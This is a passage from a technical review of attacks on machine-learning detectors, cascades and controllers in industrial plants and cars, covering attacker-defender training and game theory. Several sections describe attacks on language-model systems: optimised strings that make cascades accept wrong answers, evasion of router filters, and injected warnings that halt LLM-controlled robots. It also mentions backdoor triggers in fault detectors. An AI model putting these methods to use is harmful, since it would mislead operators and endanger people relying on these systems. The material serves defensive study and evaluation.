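They also tried three simple defences: compressing the image, adding noise and reducing the number of colours. Compression worked best but did not restore normal routing. Changing how the system learns to escalate may be more promising. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) proposes a training method called SARD, which performed well against the paper's own attacks. SARD's theoretical guarantees concern consistency, which means roughly that training approaches the best possible rule as data increase, so they do not rule out a successful attack.

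### Making wrong answers final

Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, attacked text cascades that use a separate decision module, a small language model that reads the first model's answer and either accepts it or escalates the question. The attacker can only add a string of text to the question. In the strongest version of the attack, the attacker has complete knowledge of the first model and the decision module, and optimises the string first to make the first model's answer wrong and then to steer the module's decision.

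The attack always tries to escalate questions that the first model still answers correctly. The attacker also chooses a share p of the wrong answers to try to escalate, and tries to make the decision module accept the rest. The table gives results for one cascade that classifies news headlines. The last column shows accuracy when a filter removes suspicious patterns of characters.

| | Accuracy | Mean token cost | Accuracy with filter |
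|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.0% | 13.43 | – |
| p = 0 | 23.0% | 7.26 | 50.0% |
| p = 0.2 | 41.0% | 14.62 | 66.0% |
| p = 0.6 | 50.0% | 18.34 | 63.5% |
| p = 1 | 63.0% | 22.45 | 73.5% |

When p is 0, wrong answers become final and the cascade costs less to run. Setting p to 1 raises the cost by two thirds, but the large model corrects many of the errors. The study's largest effects, an 84.6% relative loss of accuracy and a 148.9% increase in token cost, also come from opposite settings.

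Most of the lost accuracy came from the chain and not from the large model. In one test, the cascade's accuracy fell from 78% to 21%, while the large model alone still answered 63% of the altered questions correctly, down from 76%. The decision module's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 18%. Sun and colleagues express the difference in a formula. For two stages, it is

cascade's error rate − large model's error rate = P(accept) × (E₁ − E₂)

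where P(accept) is the share of questions on which the decision module accepts the first answer, and E₁ and E₂ are the error rates of the first model and the large model on those questions. An attacker can widen the gap by making the module accept more answers or by making the accepted answers worse. Sun and colleagues conclude that a cascade is less accurate than its large model even without an attack, provided that E₁ is higher than E₂. That condition did not hold here, since the cascade's 78% was slightly better than the large model's 76%.

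Strings built for one cascade also worked on others with different models. Accuracy fell by 36% to 55% on cascades of open models and by 17% to 21% on cascades of commercial ones. In the main results, the attack on commercial models also lowered cost by 15% to 45%, because this version of the attack (p = 0) makes the cascade stop early, although Sun and colleagues describe it as increasing cost.

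None of the four defences tested worked well. With p at 0, random noise raised accuracy on the headlines only from 23% to 29%. Three filters helped more, but stricter settings also damaged harmless questions. The strictest setting stopped about 80% of attacks but wrongly altered 45.5% of normal inputs, while the mildest stopped at most 16% of attacks and altered 2% of normal inputs.

Detectors trained on known attacks have done better. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents one for routers, which choose a model before any model has answered. It detected over 99% of existing attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of normal queries. Attackers who adapt to a filter are harder to detect. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) found that a filter for improbable text fails once the attacker also optimises the text added to the query to look probable.

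### What would carry over to a plant

What these results mean for industrial cascades is a matter of inference, but the cost formula applies to both. In the previous section's example cascade, where the second detector costs 100 units per window, the mean cost was about 6 units. If an attacker raises the escalated share from 5% to 60%, it becomes

1 + 0.60 × 100 = 61 units

The delay would probably matter more than the extra computation. Suppose the second detector can handle 10% of all windows, twice its normal load. If it receives 60%, six minutes of work arrive every minute, so after one minute the queue is five minutes long. That is long enough for the tank in the first section to overflow, which happens five minutes after the valve should have closed.

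An intruder in a plant would not want the real attack to reach a better detector, so forced escalation is useful there mainly as a diversion. Its effect depends on how many inputs the intruder controls. If 50 sensors each send their own windows, an intruder who controls one sensor can raise the share of escalated windows only from 5% to about 7%. A car's CAN network is more exposed because any unit can affect every window by sending messages. If CANMentor's cloud model replied too late, the car would have to rely on its own model even for uncertain windows.

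Making the first model's mistakes final is closer to what an intruder wants. Sun and colleagues could add any text they liked, but sensor readings have to stay consistent with one another and with the physics of the plant, so the effect on a plant could be smaller.

### Errors that travel down the chain

Later stages can also fail because they rely on an earlier stage's output. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, simulated a car in which a lidar detector reports objects to a tracker, which passes their positions and speeds to the brakes. They inserted errors resembling the effects of known attacks into the detector's output, rather than attacking the lidar itself.

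When the vehicle ahead vanished from the detector's output for more than 0.4 seconds, braking started 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of highway runs ended in a collision. By then the detector had found the vehicle again, but the controller treated it as a new object. Small errors also delayed braking, by half a second when the detector overestimated distances by 20%.

### Choosing which model to fool

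An attacker who can interfere at several stages has to decide where to do it. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) treats this as a planning problem. It describes the target as a state machine, a system that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them by taking actions. The example is a self-driving car whose states are stopped, accelerating, lane keeping, decelerating, passing and parking. Each state uses its own learned models, such as a lane detector for lane keeping and a kerb detector for parking.

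The attacker wants the car to reach a target state as soon as possible. The attacker knows the whole state machine but has only limited knowledge of the models, so any attempt to cause a particular action succeeds only with some probability. The chance of moving from one state to another is then

T̃(s, a†, s′) = α(s, a†) · 1[T(s, a†) = s′] + (1 − α(s, a†)) · Σₐ P(a | s) · 1[T(s, a) = s′]

The symbols have these meanings:

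- s is the current state, s′ a possible next state, and a† the action that the attacker tries to cause.
- T̃(s, a†, s′) is the chance that the system enters s′ next.
- α(s, a†) is the chance that the attempt succeeds.
- T(s, a) is the state that follows when the system takes action a in state s.
- P(a | s) is the chance that the system would take action a in state s without an attack, and Σₐ adds up the results for all available actions.
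- 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

The first half of the formula covers success. The second half covers failure, after which the system does whatever it would have done anyway.

These probabilities define a Markov decision process, a standard model for planning when actions have uncertain results. The simplest reward, R(s), is 1 in the target state and 0 elsewhere, and a discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards worth less. The value of each state to the attacker is

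V(s) = R(s) + γ · max over a† of Σ T̃(s, a†, s′) · V(s′)

where the sum runs over all next states s′. Solving this equation for all the states together gives the attack policy, which specifies the best action to attempt in each state.

A simplified case, in which one failure ends the attempt, shows why planning ahead matters. Suppose two routes lead to the target, and each requires the attacker to fool two models:

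| | First model | Second model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Route B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

Route A starts with the model easiest to fool, but Route B is more than twice as likely to succeed. In the full framework, a failure does not end the attack. If the system stayed where it was after each failure and the attacker tried again, Route A would take an average of 1/0.9 + 1/0.2, or about 6.1 steps, and Route B would take 3.25.

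A defender would gain nothing by making the first model on Route A harder to fool, because the attacker would use Route B. Reducing the chance of fooling the second model on Route B from 0.8 to 0.3 would cut that route's chance of success to 0.15, leaving Route A, at 0.18, as the attacker's better option.

In the car example, the attacker wants the car to reach the stopped state, which it can do by decelerating or by parking. While the car is keeping its lane, the attacker's best move depends on which of those two states is easier to exploit, even if lane keeping shares no sensors with either. It also depends on how the car usually responds to obstacles. One phantom obstacle may be enough if the car usually brakes, but if it usually drives around them, the attacker has to fake a blockage across several lanes.

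The paper is work in progress and reports no experiments on deployed systems, so the success probabilities in its examples are assumptions. Choi and colleagues also assume that an attempt either causes the action the attacker intended or has no effect, but a fooled model might cause a different action. They leave open how to redesign a state machine to make such attacks harder.

### When the false alarm is the attack

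An attacker who wants to stop a car may be able to do so by setting off its safety system, which is designed to stop the car in an emergency. In simulations by Ganiuly and colleagues, a phantom obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs. No car hit anything, but a car that brakes hard for no reason risks being hit from behind. In a plant, the damage may be lost production. If a false alarm caused a full shutdown like those in the i-SDT simulations, the plant would lose more than an hour of output.

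An attacker may not need to deceive a model. *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact of a C-V2X Denial-of-Service Flooding* (2026) simulates an attacker who floods a junction with junk radio messages, so that automated cars stop receiving data from the traffic lights. Under one of the study's two fail-safe policies, the cars brake and wait until the data return. Attackers can also prepare false alarms in advance. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes tampering with a detector's training data so that a hidden trigger makes healthy equipment look faulty, which leads to disruption and needless maintenance.

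*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested four language models as controllers of a simulated household robot by inserting short safety warnings into the transcript of what the robot heard. With no defence, the five most effective phrases stopped the robot in 45% to 84% of trials, depending on the model. Two different warnings worked better than the same one repeated, apparently because the models treated them as independent evidence of an emergency, although both came from the same attacker.

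The defences in that study were instructions to the model, and they show how hard it is to make a model ignore false alarms without also ignoring real ones. Telling the models to distrust audio cut the average rate of stops from 67.6% to 11.7%, but all four models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. One of them still failed to continue its task in 98% of trials, mostly because it kept acknowledging the warnings. Steinberg and Gal recommend checking who is speaking before the text reaches the model.

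Bouferroum and colleagues set false-alarm attacks aside because limiting the rate of alerts can mitigate them. Rate limiting protects an operator from a flood of messages, but it does not help if a single alarm shuts down the plant. *SoK*, the review of industrial detectors, warns that even automatically blocking suspicious traffic can do more harm than the suspected attack.

The harm a false alarm does depends on the response. *Optimal Attack against Cyber-Physical Control Systems with Reactive Attack Mitigation* (2017) simulated a controller that estimates the size of an attack and corrects for it. With a poor estimate, a low alarm threshold was very harmful because the controller altered readings that were already right. With a perfect estimate, false alarms did no harm because the controller estimated an attack of size zero and changed nothing. An attacker therefore gains less from a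 false alarm when the system responds in proportion to the estimated attack than when it shuts down.

### Audits, limits, fixed rules and people

Random audits can reveal attacks that slip past the first model. CITADEL's second stage recognised most of Magmaw's disguised jamming when given it, so auditing a few discarded windows would probably have exposed the attack. But detection can be slow if audits are rare. Suppose a cascade audits 0.5% of discarded windows, and the second detector recognises 90% of those under attack. If the outcomes for different windows are independent, a 95% chance of at least one alarm requires about 660 attack windows, or nearly two hours with ten-second windows. Auditing 5% would reduce this to about 11 minutes. In the example cascade, however, it would raise the mean computation from 6 to nearly 11 units and could almost double the number of false alarms.

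Limiting escalation reduces the second detector's workload, but a crude limit helps an attacker hide. If the first detector flags 60% of windows and the second can check only 10% of all windows, choosing among the flagged windows at random leaves five out of six unchecked. The example cascade's detection rate would fall from 85.5% to about 14%. A separate limit for each sensor or network device would stop one compromised source from using up the capacity meant for the others.

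A sudden rise in escalation is also a warning sign. *Rerouting LLM Routers* suggests looking for users whose queries reach the strong model unusually often, and Sun and colleagues recommend similar monitoring. This should be easier in a plant, which has a fixed list of devices, than in a public service with anonymous users.

Fixed rules can prevent the worst outcomes whatever the learned models output. In the tank, a mechanical float switch could close the inlet when the water reaches 1 m. A rule that relies on the same sensor data as the models offers less protection. *Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (2024) examines a filter that uses a mathematical model of the system to block unsafe commands. False readings can make the system appear well inside its safe range, so the filter lets unsafe commands through.

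Simple rules also helped in the simulated car. One rule allowed emergency braking only after an obstacle had appeared in three consecutive frames. This cut false braking by 63.7%, although an attacker who knew the rule could try to make the phantom last longer. Another rule slowed the car whenever detections became unstable. This reduced collisions after an obstacle vanished from 27.3% to 9.4% of highway runs, but journeys took 6.8% longer.

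Official guidance also favours human involvement. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in six other countries, ends by stressing human decisions, fail-safe mechanisms and anomaly detection, according to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*. Whether a person can confirm an alarm in time depends on the process. An operator who takes two minutes can still keep a tank from overflowing if it would take five minutes to fill, but a car at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres in two seconds. An attacker can also cause alarm fatigue beforehand by setting off many false alarms.

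A brief automatic step, such as closing the tank's inlet for two minutes, gives an operator time to decide. But an attacker who triggers it every two minutes will keep the inlet shut until the tank runs dry. The controller therefore needs a limit on how often it can repeat the step without the operator's approval, and the float switch must still work once that limit is reached.

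## Training attacker and defender models against each other

The detectors in the previous sections learned from fixed recordings, and an attacker trying to evade them adapted afterwards. In attacker–defender training, the attacker adapts while the detector is still learning. An attacker model searches for attacks that the current detector handles badly, the detector trains on them, and the attacker searches again. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on an opponent's decisions, shows which strategies the two sides should settle on and why the simplest version of this training can keep cycling through the same strategies instead.

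### A game with two sensors

Suppose an attacker can falsify either sensor A, causing 4 units of damage, or sensor B, causing 1. The defender can watch only one sensor, perhaps because a second detector can process only one sensor's readings. An attack on the watched sensor does no damage. Each side chooses without knowing the other's choice.

| Damage | Defender watches A | Defender watches B |
|---|---|---|
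| Attacker strikes A | 0 | 4 |
| Attacker strikes B | 1 | 0 |

This is a zero-sum game, because the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses.

A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent strategy. If the defender always watches sensor A, which looks like the better one to watch, the attacker's best response is to strike sensor B. The defender's best response is then to watch B, so the attacker switches to striking A and the defender goes back to watching A. This cycle never ends, because in every cell of the table one side would do better by switching.

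The way out is to choose at random, with the right probabilities. If the defender watches A with probability q, a strike on A does 4(1 − q) units of damage on average and a strike on B does q. The attacker will pick the larger, so the defender should make the larger one as small as possible, which happens when the two are equal:

4(1 − q) = q, so q = 0.8

Either strike then does 0.8 units of damage on average. The attacker can do the same calculation. If the attacker strikes A with probability p, the expected damage is 1 − p when the defender watches A and 4p when the defender watches B. These are equal at p = 0.2, where the expected damage is again 0.8.

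The two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The attacker strikes the more valuable sensor only 20% of the time because the defender watches it closely. The defender would lose 1 unit by always watching A and 2 units by tossing a coin to decide which sensor to watch.

Landolt, Würsch and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity*, give the general form. Let M(i, j) be the damage when the attacker chooses action i and the defender chooses action j, and let xᵢ and yⱼ be the probabilities of those choices. The expected damage is

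E(x, y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ · M(i, j) · yⱼ

and the solution satisfies

max over x of min over y of E(x, y) = min over y of max over x of E(x, y)

The left side is the average damage when the attacker picks the mix of attacks that does the most damage even after the defender's best reply. The right side is the average damage when the defender picks the mix of defences that allows the least damage even after the attacker's best reply. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two amounts are equal whenever both sides have a finite number of choices. A defender who plays the equilibrium mix therefore does not need to predict what the attacker will do. In the example, this mix limits any attacker to at most 0.8 units of damage on average.

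That guarantee holds only if the attacker cannot see which sensor the defender is watching. An attacker who could see this would always strike the other sensor and do 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 units of damage on average. Against such an attacker, the defender would do better to watch A all the time and lose 1 unit.

A real attack unfolds over many steps, and each step changes what is possible next. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes this version, a zero-sum Markov game. At every step the controller and the adversary act at the same time, the system moves to a new state, and the controller pays a cost c. The controller tries to minimise, and the adversary to maximise, the expected value of

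c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …

where γ is a discount factor, as in the attack-planning equation earlier. If the numbers of states and actions are finite, such a game has at least one equilibrium, according to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026). Nobody can write out the damage table for a whole plant, though, so both sides have to learn their strategies from experience.

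### What "adversarial" can mean

Researchers use the word "adversarial" for several kinds of training, and only some involve a learned attacker.

Adversarial training in the usual sense makes one model less sensitive to small changes in its input. For each training example x with the correct label y, a program looks for the change δ, within a set limit, that increases the model's error most. It then adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the error on the changed example:

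min over θ of the average of [max over δ of error(θ, x + δ, y)]

The formula has the same min–max shape as the game, but the opponent is a calculation that starts afresh for each example, with no lasting strategy. The calculation usually does not account for what the changed readings would do to the plant. One of the industrial ensembles mentioned earlier used this sort of training.

In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, two models do learn against each other, but neither is an attacker. A generator G turns random numbers z into fake data, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that a piece of data is real. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *MAD-GAN*, applied this to sequences of sensor readings from SWaT and WADI, with the standard objective

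min over G of max over D of { average of log D(x) + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) }

where x is a real sequence. All the real sequences came from normal operation. The generator therefore succeeds by imitating a healthy plant, and nothing in its training rewards damage or concealment.

After training, MAD-GAN uses both the generator and the discriminator to score new readings. It searches for the generator input that produces the closest match to the readings, then combines the remaining difference, called the residual, with the discriminator's output. Its best F1 scores were 0.77 on SWaT and 0.37 on WADI.

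Li and colleagues also write that MAD-GAN reached nearly 100% precision and recall on SWaT, but the two figures come from different settings. The setting with 99.99% precision had a recall of only 54.8%, and the one with 99.98% recall had a precision of 12.2%. That precision is about the share of SWaT data under attack, so this version flagged almost everything. After the first few rounds of training, recall kept swinging from one round to the next, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of instability.

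Much simpler detectors have since done better. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* reports an F1 of 0.474 on WADI for an ordinary autoencoder. In *Position*, Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested PCA, a simple reconstruction method, which scored 0.833 on SWaT and 0.501 on WADI. USAD and TranAD, two neural detectors trained partly adversarially, scored 0.772 and 0.799 on SWaT and no more than 0.340 on WADI. When Sarfraz and colleagues trained a simple linear model to copy TranAD's outputs, the copy scored 0.800 on SWaT, so TranAD's extra complexity seems not to have improved detection on that dataset.

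These studies prepared the data differently, and most of the scores rely on thresholds chosen using the attack labels. Still, Li and colleagues had reported a score of only 0.23 for PCA on SWaT. Such a large difference for the same method suggests that MAD-GAN's original lead was due in large part to weak baselines. Sarfraz and colleagues also consider SWaT too flawed to keep using as a benchmark.

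Reinforcement learning with two opposing agents comes closest to the game between attacker and defender. The attacker model learns by trial and reward which sequence of actions does the most damage, and it can give up an early gain for a larger one later. The defender learns in the same way.

The attacker has to learn too, or the defender trains only against fixed opponents. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026) trains a defender of an industrial network against three specified attackers. One attacks the physical process directly, one explores the network first, and one avoids components that the defender has recently reset. The third reacts to the defender, but according to rules the researchers set in advance, so the defender could learn to beat all three and still be vulnerable to a fourth.

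### Taking turns

The usual procedure alternates between the two sides:

1. Freeze the defender, so that it stops learning.
2. Train the attacker against it.
3. Collect the attacks that the attacker has found and record how the plant behaves under them.
4. Retrain the defender on the new attacks together with old attacks and normal data.
5. Repeat until the attacker finds little that is new or the time runs out.

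Learning is simpler when either the attacker or the defender is held fixed, because the game then becomes a Markov decision process for the other side. This is the same kind of planning problem that an attacker faces when choosing which of a car's models to fool.

Step 4 includes old attacks to prevent the cycle between the two sensors. A defender retrained only on the latest attacks would watch B after a strike on B and stop watching A. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) traces the problem to an implicit assumption in this kind of training, that whatever beats the latest opponent also beats all the earlier ones. The assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, where a long series of improvements can bring a player back to the start. *DiffFP* (2025) adds that learning can stall even in games without such cycles, for example because the model is too simple to represent a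 better strategy.

One remedy is fictitious play, in which each side plays the best response to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these frequencies approach equilibrium in any zero-sum game, a result that *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) restates. In the two-sensor game, the share of rounds in which the defender chooses A would approach 80%, and the attacker's share would approach 20%, although each side would keep switching.

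Another remedy, the double oracle method, keeps a list of strategies for each side. As *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) describes it, the method first computes the equilibrium of the smaller game in which both sides may use only their listed strategies. It then finds each side's best response, among all possible strategies, to the other's equilibrium mix, adds any new responses to the lists, and repeats.

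Suppose that, in the two-sensor example, the attacker's list begins with "strike A" and the defender's with "watch A". The attacker's best response to "watch A" is to strike B, so "strike B" is added to the attacker's list. In the new small game the attacker always strikes B, so the defender's best response, "watch B", is added to the defender's list. The small game is now the same as the full game. Its equilibrium is the 80/20 mix, and neither side has anything to add. When there are thousands of possible strategies, the method may need only a few of them.

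### Attacks on road navigation

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2026) uses this method to train a detector for navigation apps. These apps estimate traffic from drivers' phones, so an attacker who feeds them false data can make a clear road look jammed and send cars elsewhere. The simulated attacker sees the whole road network and adds false delays to the reported travel times to make everyone's journeys as long as possible. The detector sees only the reported times over the last few steps and decides whether to raise an alarm, which ends the attack if it is correct.

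Eghtesad and colleagues started both the attacker's and the defender's lists of strategies with doing nothing. In each round, they trained a new attacker by reinforcement learning and then a new detector. They tested the result on two artificial road networks and on a model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, that has 24 junctions and 76 road segments. The learned attack was 11% to 22% more effective than the better of two hand-designed attacks, measured by total travel time. The learned detector did 4% to 34% better than the best alternative defence.

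The double oracle method is guaranteed to reach equilibrium only if the best responses are exact, and a neural network finds only approximate ones. Eghtesad and colleagues report that the strategies still settled after a few rounds. But they would also settle if the attacker's training had stalled, which would make the detector look safer than it was. Weak searches for attacks similarly misled the designers of the image classifiers that Tramèr and colleagues broke.

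False alarms hurt the defender but, in this model, don't benefit the attacker, so the game is not strictly zero-sum. The penalty for false alarms depends on both players' strategies, because an alarm is false only if no attack is under way, and the attacker decides when to attack. Eghtesad and colleagues are therefore not quite right that it depends only on the defender's strategy, which is their reason for treating the game as equivalent to a zero-sum one. If the attacker benefited from false alarms, for example because it wanted a plant to shut down, the game would be closer to zero-sum.

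Other designers drop the zero-sum form. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) trains a self-driving car against an attacker that is rewarded only for safety-critical failures, while the car also has to make progress along the road. The two aims are not exact opposites, so the min–max equation no longer applies.

Training models this way requires a fast simulator. In the industrial-network study with three specified attackers, one training run covered 50,000 episodes. Testing a trained defender on a more realistic emulated network took about 17 hours for 20 episodes. At that rate, 50,000 episodes would take nearly five years.

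### Evo-Defender

*Developing a Strong CPS Defender* (Hu, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes Evo-Defender, a system that alternates between finding attacks and retraining a detector. The researchers tested it on the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant and on a real robotic arm that stacks six plastic blocks into a pyramid.

The attacker is a search program guided by a neural network that predicts how the plant will respond. It makes up 100 candidate attacks, each a set of changes to sensor readings, actuator commands or controller settings, and gives each one a score with two parts. The first measures how close the predicted readings come to a safety limit. For a reading v with a safe range from L to H, it is

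1 − min(v − L, H − v) / (H − L)

The first part of the score equals 0.5 in the middle of the range and 1 at either limit, and it keeps rising with distance beyond the limit. The second part is higher for attacks whose predicted effects differ from those of earlier attacks, so the program does not keep finding the same overflow. The program can also recombine and alter the candidates, as in a genetic algorithm, before it picks one at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked. In the tests, the genetic version reached a wider range of abnormal states than random search alone.

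Hu and colleagues say they want attacks that the detector misses, but neither part of the score rewards an attack for evading it. The system runs whatever attack the search produces and keeps the data only if the detector made a mistake. The detector's errors therefore determine what it learns next, but the attacker does not adapt to the detector's weaknesses, so it does not play a best response in the game-theoretic sense.

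The defender is a small neural network that starts with random weights and labels short windows of data as normal or under attack. After each batch of mistakes, which include false alarms, it learns from them together with a small stock of typical older examples. Hu and colleagues call this incremental learning, and it saves storing and relearning the whole history. Because the search produces far more normal data than attack data, they also added a penalty to the training error:

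total error = classification error + (λ / B) × |correct normal windows − correct attack windows|

Here B is the number of windows in a training batch and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The last addition resets neurons that have stopped contributing, because a network trained for a long time can lose its ability to learn.

The researchers ran 336 attacks on the chemical plant (223 for training and 113 for testing) and 300 on the arm (200 for training and 100 for testing). Some attacks did no harm. The final test used the 103 new attacks that forced the chemical plant to shut down and the 44 that disrupted the arm without setting off its built-in alarm. The comparison models were three neural networks that predict the next readings and raise an alarm when the prediction error is large.

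| Unseen attacks | Plant: detected | Plant: false alarms | Arm: detected | Arm: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo-Defender | 86.4% | 6.8% | 86.4% | 0% |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 36.9% | 18.2% | 0% |
| GRU (a network for sequences) | 100% | 34.9% | 11.4% | 0% |
| LSTM | 100% | 34.9% | 31.8% | 0% |

All the figures are shares of test runs. On the plant, Evo-Defender missed 14 attacks that every competitor found, but it raised false alarms in seven runs, while the competitors did so in 36 to 38. Each run simulated five hours of operation before the attack. If the false alarms all came in those hours, Evo-Defender raised about one every three simulated days.

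Sensor drift probably explains most of the competitors' false alarms. Hu and colleagues added small, harmless shifts to the readings in some runs and labelled them as normal. Judging by their scores on single windows, the competitors flagged about 35% of normal windows, almost the same as the share of runs in which they raised false alarms. Their alarms may have been on almost continuously in runs with drift and off in the others. In that case, about a third of their "detections" mean little, because the alarm was already on when the attack began.

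Evo-Defender had learned from runs with drift, but Hu and colleagues do not say what data they used to train the three competitors. Detectors of this type usually learn from normal operation alone. If these did, the test compared a detector that had seen both drift and labelled attacks with three that may have seen neither. The study does not include a fairer comparison, which would train the same small network once on all 223 attacks and measure how much the loop improves on that.

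The result on the arm is more convincing. Most of the arm's signals are simple on/off values, and an attack may change only a few of them. The total prediction error then stays small, so the competitors miss the attack, whereas a model trained on labelled attacks can learn which few signals matter. This is good evidence for using attack data on such a machine, though again not for the attacker–defender loop in particular.

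Evo-Defender looks weaker on single windows from the chemical plant, where its recall was 36.4%, compared with about 97% for the competitors. It can still find most attacks because an attack covers many windows, and the system raises an alarm only after at least 100 flagged segments in a row. But if it flags only a third of an attack's windows, they may be the last third, shortly before the plant shuts down. Hu and colleagues report no detection times. They report 92% accuracy on these windows, compared with 69% for the competitors, but only about 11% of the windows were under attack, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored about 89%.

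The three additions to the learning method helped in further tests. With all of them, the plant's defender met a looser stopping rule after 68 recorded runs. Without any, it used 224, nearly the whole training set, and its accuracy stayed lower throughout because it kept forgetting earlier attacks. The arm's defender used 115 runs with the additions and 156 without them. With only the replay of old examples, the plant's defender improved at first but later failed to learn from new data.

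In all these results, "unseen" attacks are only new attacks from the same search program. The next section examines whether such gains hold against attackers from outside the training loop.

### Local defenders with a coordinator

A large plant may need several defenders. *Hierarchical Adversarially-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Alqithami, 2025) simulates a factory with eight subsystems, each run by a PLC and protected by its own learned defender. A coordinator receives summaries from all eight. The system, called HAMARL, trains the defenders and coordinator alongside a learned attacker. Alqithami calls this adversarial training, although it has little to do with altered inputs.

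Each local defender chooses between doing nothing, raising an alert, isolating its subsystem and installing security updates. The coordinator can cut off part of the network, order updates across the factory or restart a compromised machine. The attacker can scan the network, spread from one subsystem to another, flood the network with traffic or falsify data. Its reward grows with the number of subsystems it holds and how long it holds them.

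A local defender gets +1 for a correct detection, −0.2 for a false alarm and −1 for a miss. If it estimates the probability of an attack as p, its expected reward is p − 0.2(1 − p) for raising an alarm and −p for staying silent. Raising an alarm is better whenever p exceeds 1/11, or about 9%, so alarms are worthwhile with up to ten false alarms for each real attack. The coordinator receives a reward for uptime and small penalties for each compromised subsystem and for downtime.

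HAMARL's competitors were a rule-based detector and a group of learned defenders without a coordinator. These are averages over three runs:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based detector | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 50.2% |
| Learned defenders, no coordinator | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 6.7% |
| HAMARL | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 6.7% |

HAMARL's coordinator made no visible difference to the results, despite the abstract's claim that HAMARL substantially outperforms other multi-agent methods. The coordinator slowed training by a factor of about three with eight defenders and about seven with 24. Both learned systems easily beat the rule-based detector, but that detector did no better than chance, flagging 48% of attacks and 50% of normal cases.

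The rule-based detector was also the fastest, with a mean time to detection of 99, compared with about 500 for both learned systems (the paper gives no unit). A detector that raises an alarm half the time will detect most attacks early, but the figures still do not support the claim that HAMARL shortens response times.

The results also do not show whether the learned attacker helped, because Alqithami did not train a version of HAMARL against fixed or random attacks and test it against the same opponents.

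The paper offers a proof that training converges to a local equilibrium, where no agent can gain by slightly changing its own strategy. But the proof treats each agent's update as a best response to the other agents' fixed strategies. In the two-sensor game, such updates cycle forever.

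## How far training against a learned attacker protects a system

Hu and colleagues tested Evo-Defender only on attacks from its own search program, but a real intruder will use other methods. Training against a learned attacker is therefore useful only if a defender that beats its training attacker also beats attackers it has never met. That would follow if three things were true:

1. The training attacker can do whatever a real intruder could do, and searches well enough to find the attacks that work.
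2. The simulator responds to an attack as the real plant would.
3. The defender still detects old attacks after learning about new ones.

Even then, nobody would know whether the defender was safe without testing it against an independently built attacker, because a good score against the training attacker may show only that the defender has learned to stop that particular attacker.

### ARC: a contest on a simulated chemical plant

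*Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (Malikussaid and Sutiyo, 2025) describes a training contest called ARC and reports results for the Tennessee Eastman chemical plant. The contest runs on a digital twin, which combines equations for the reactor's chemistry and heat with a neural network that corrects their errors.

The attacker learns by reinforcement learning. At each step it receives the plant's readings and the detector's latest anomaly score, then changes actuator settings within realistic limits. Its reward is

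R = w₁ × disruption − w₂ × detection score

where disruption measures how far the plant has moved from its normal settings and towards its safety limits, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set the balance between damage and stealth. The defender is an ensemble of an LSTM, an autoencoder and an isolation forest. The detection score is the highest anomaly score from any of the three, so the attacker does best by keeping all of them quiet. This brings it much closer to a best response than Evo-Defender's search.

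After each round of attacker training, the defender trains on a fixed mixture of 50% normal data, 20% new attacks, 10% altered versions of the new attacks, and 20% old attacks to prevent forgetting. The altered versions differ from the originals in the few readings that most affect the detector's output, which should stop the attacker and defender from adapting only to each other.

One attack that emerged had two stages. The attacker changed one setting so slowly, over 90 minutes, that the original detector classified the change as ordinary drift. The attacker then changed two other settings suddenly, and the combination led to a cascading failure. The table shows the ensemble's performance before and after the contest.

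| Attack | F1 before | F1 after | Delay before | Delay after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by ARC's attacker | 0.65 | 0.89 | over 1,200 s, often missed | 210 s |
| Replay of old data | 0.73 | 0.93 | 450 s | 65 s |

Malikussaid and Sutiyo also tested the system with parts removed. F1 on the attacker's own attacks fell from 0.89 to 0.82 without the LSTM and to 0.80 without the autoencoder. With all three detectors but no attacker–defender training, it was back at 0.65. They conclude that this training contributes more than any single detector.

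### Is the test circular?

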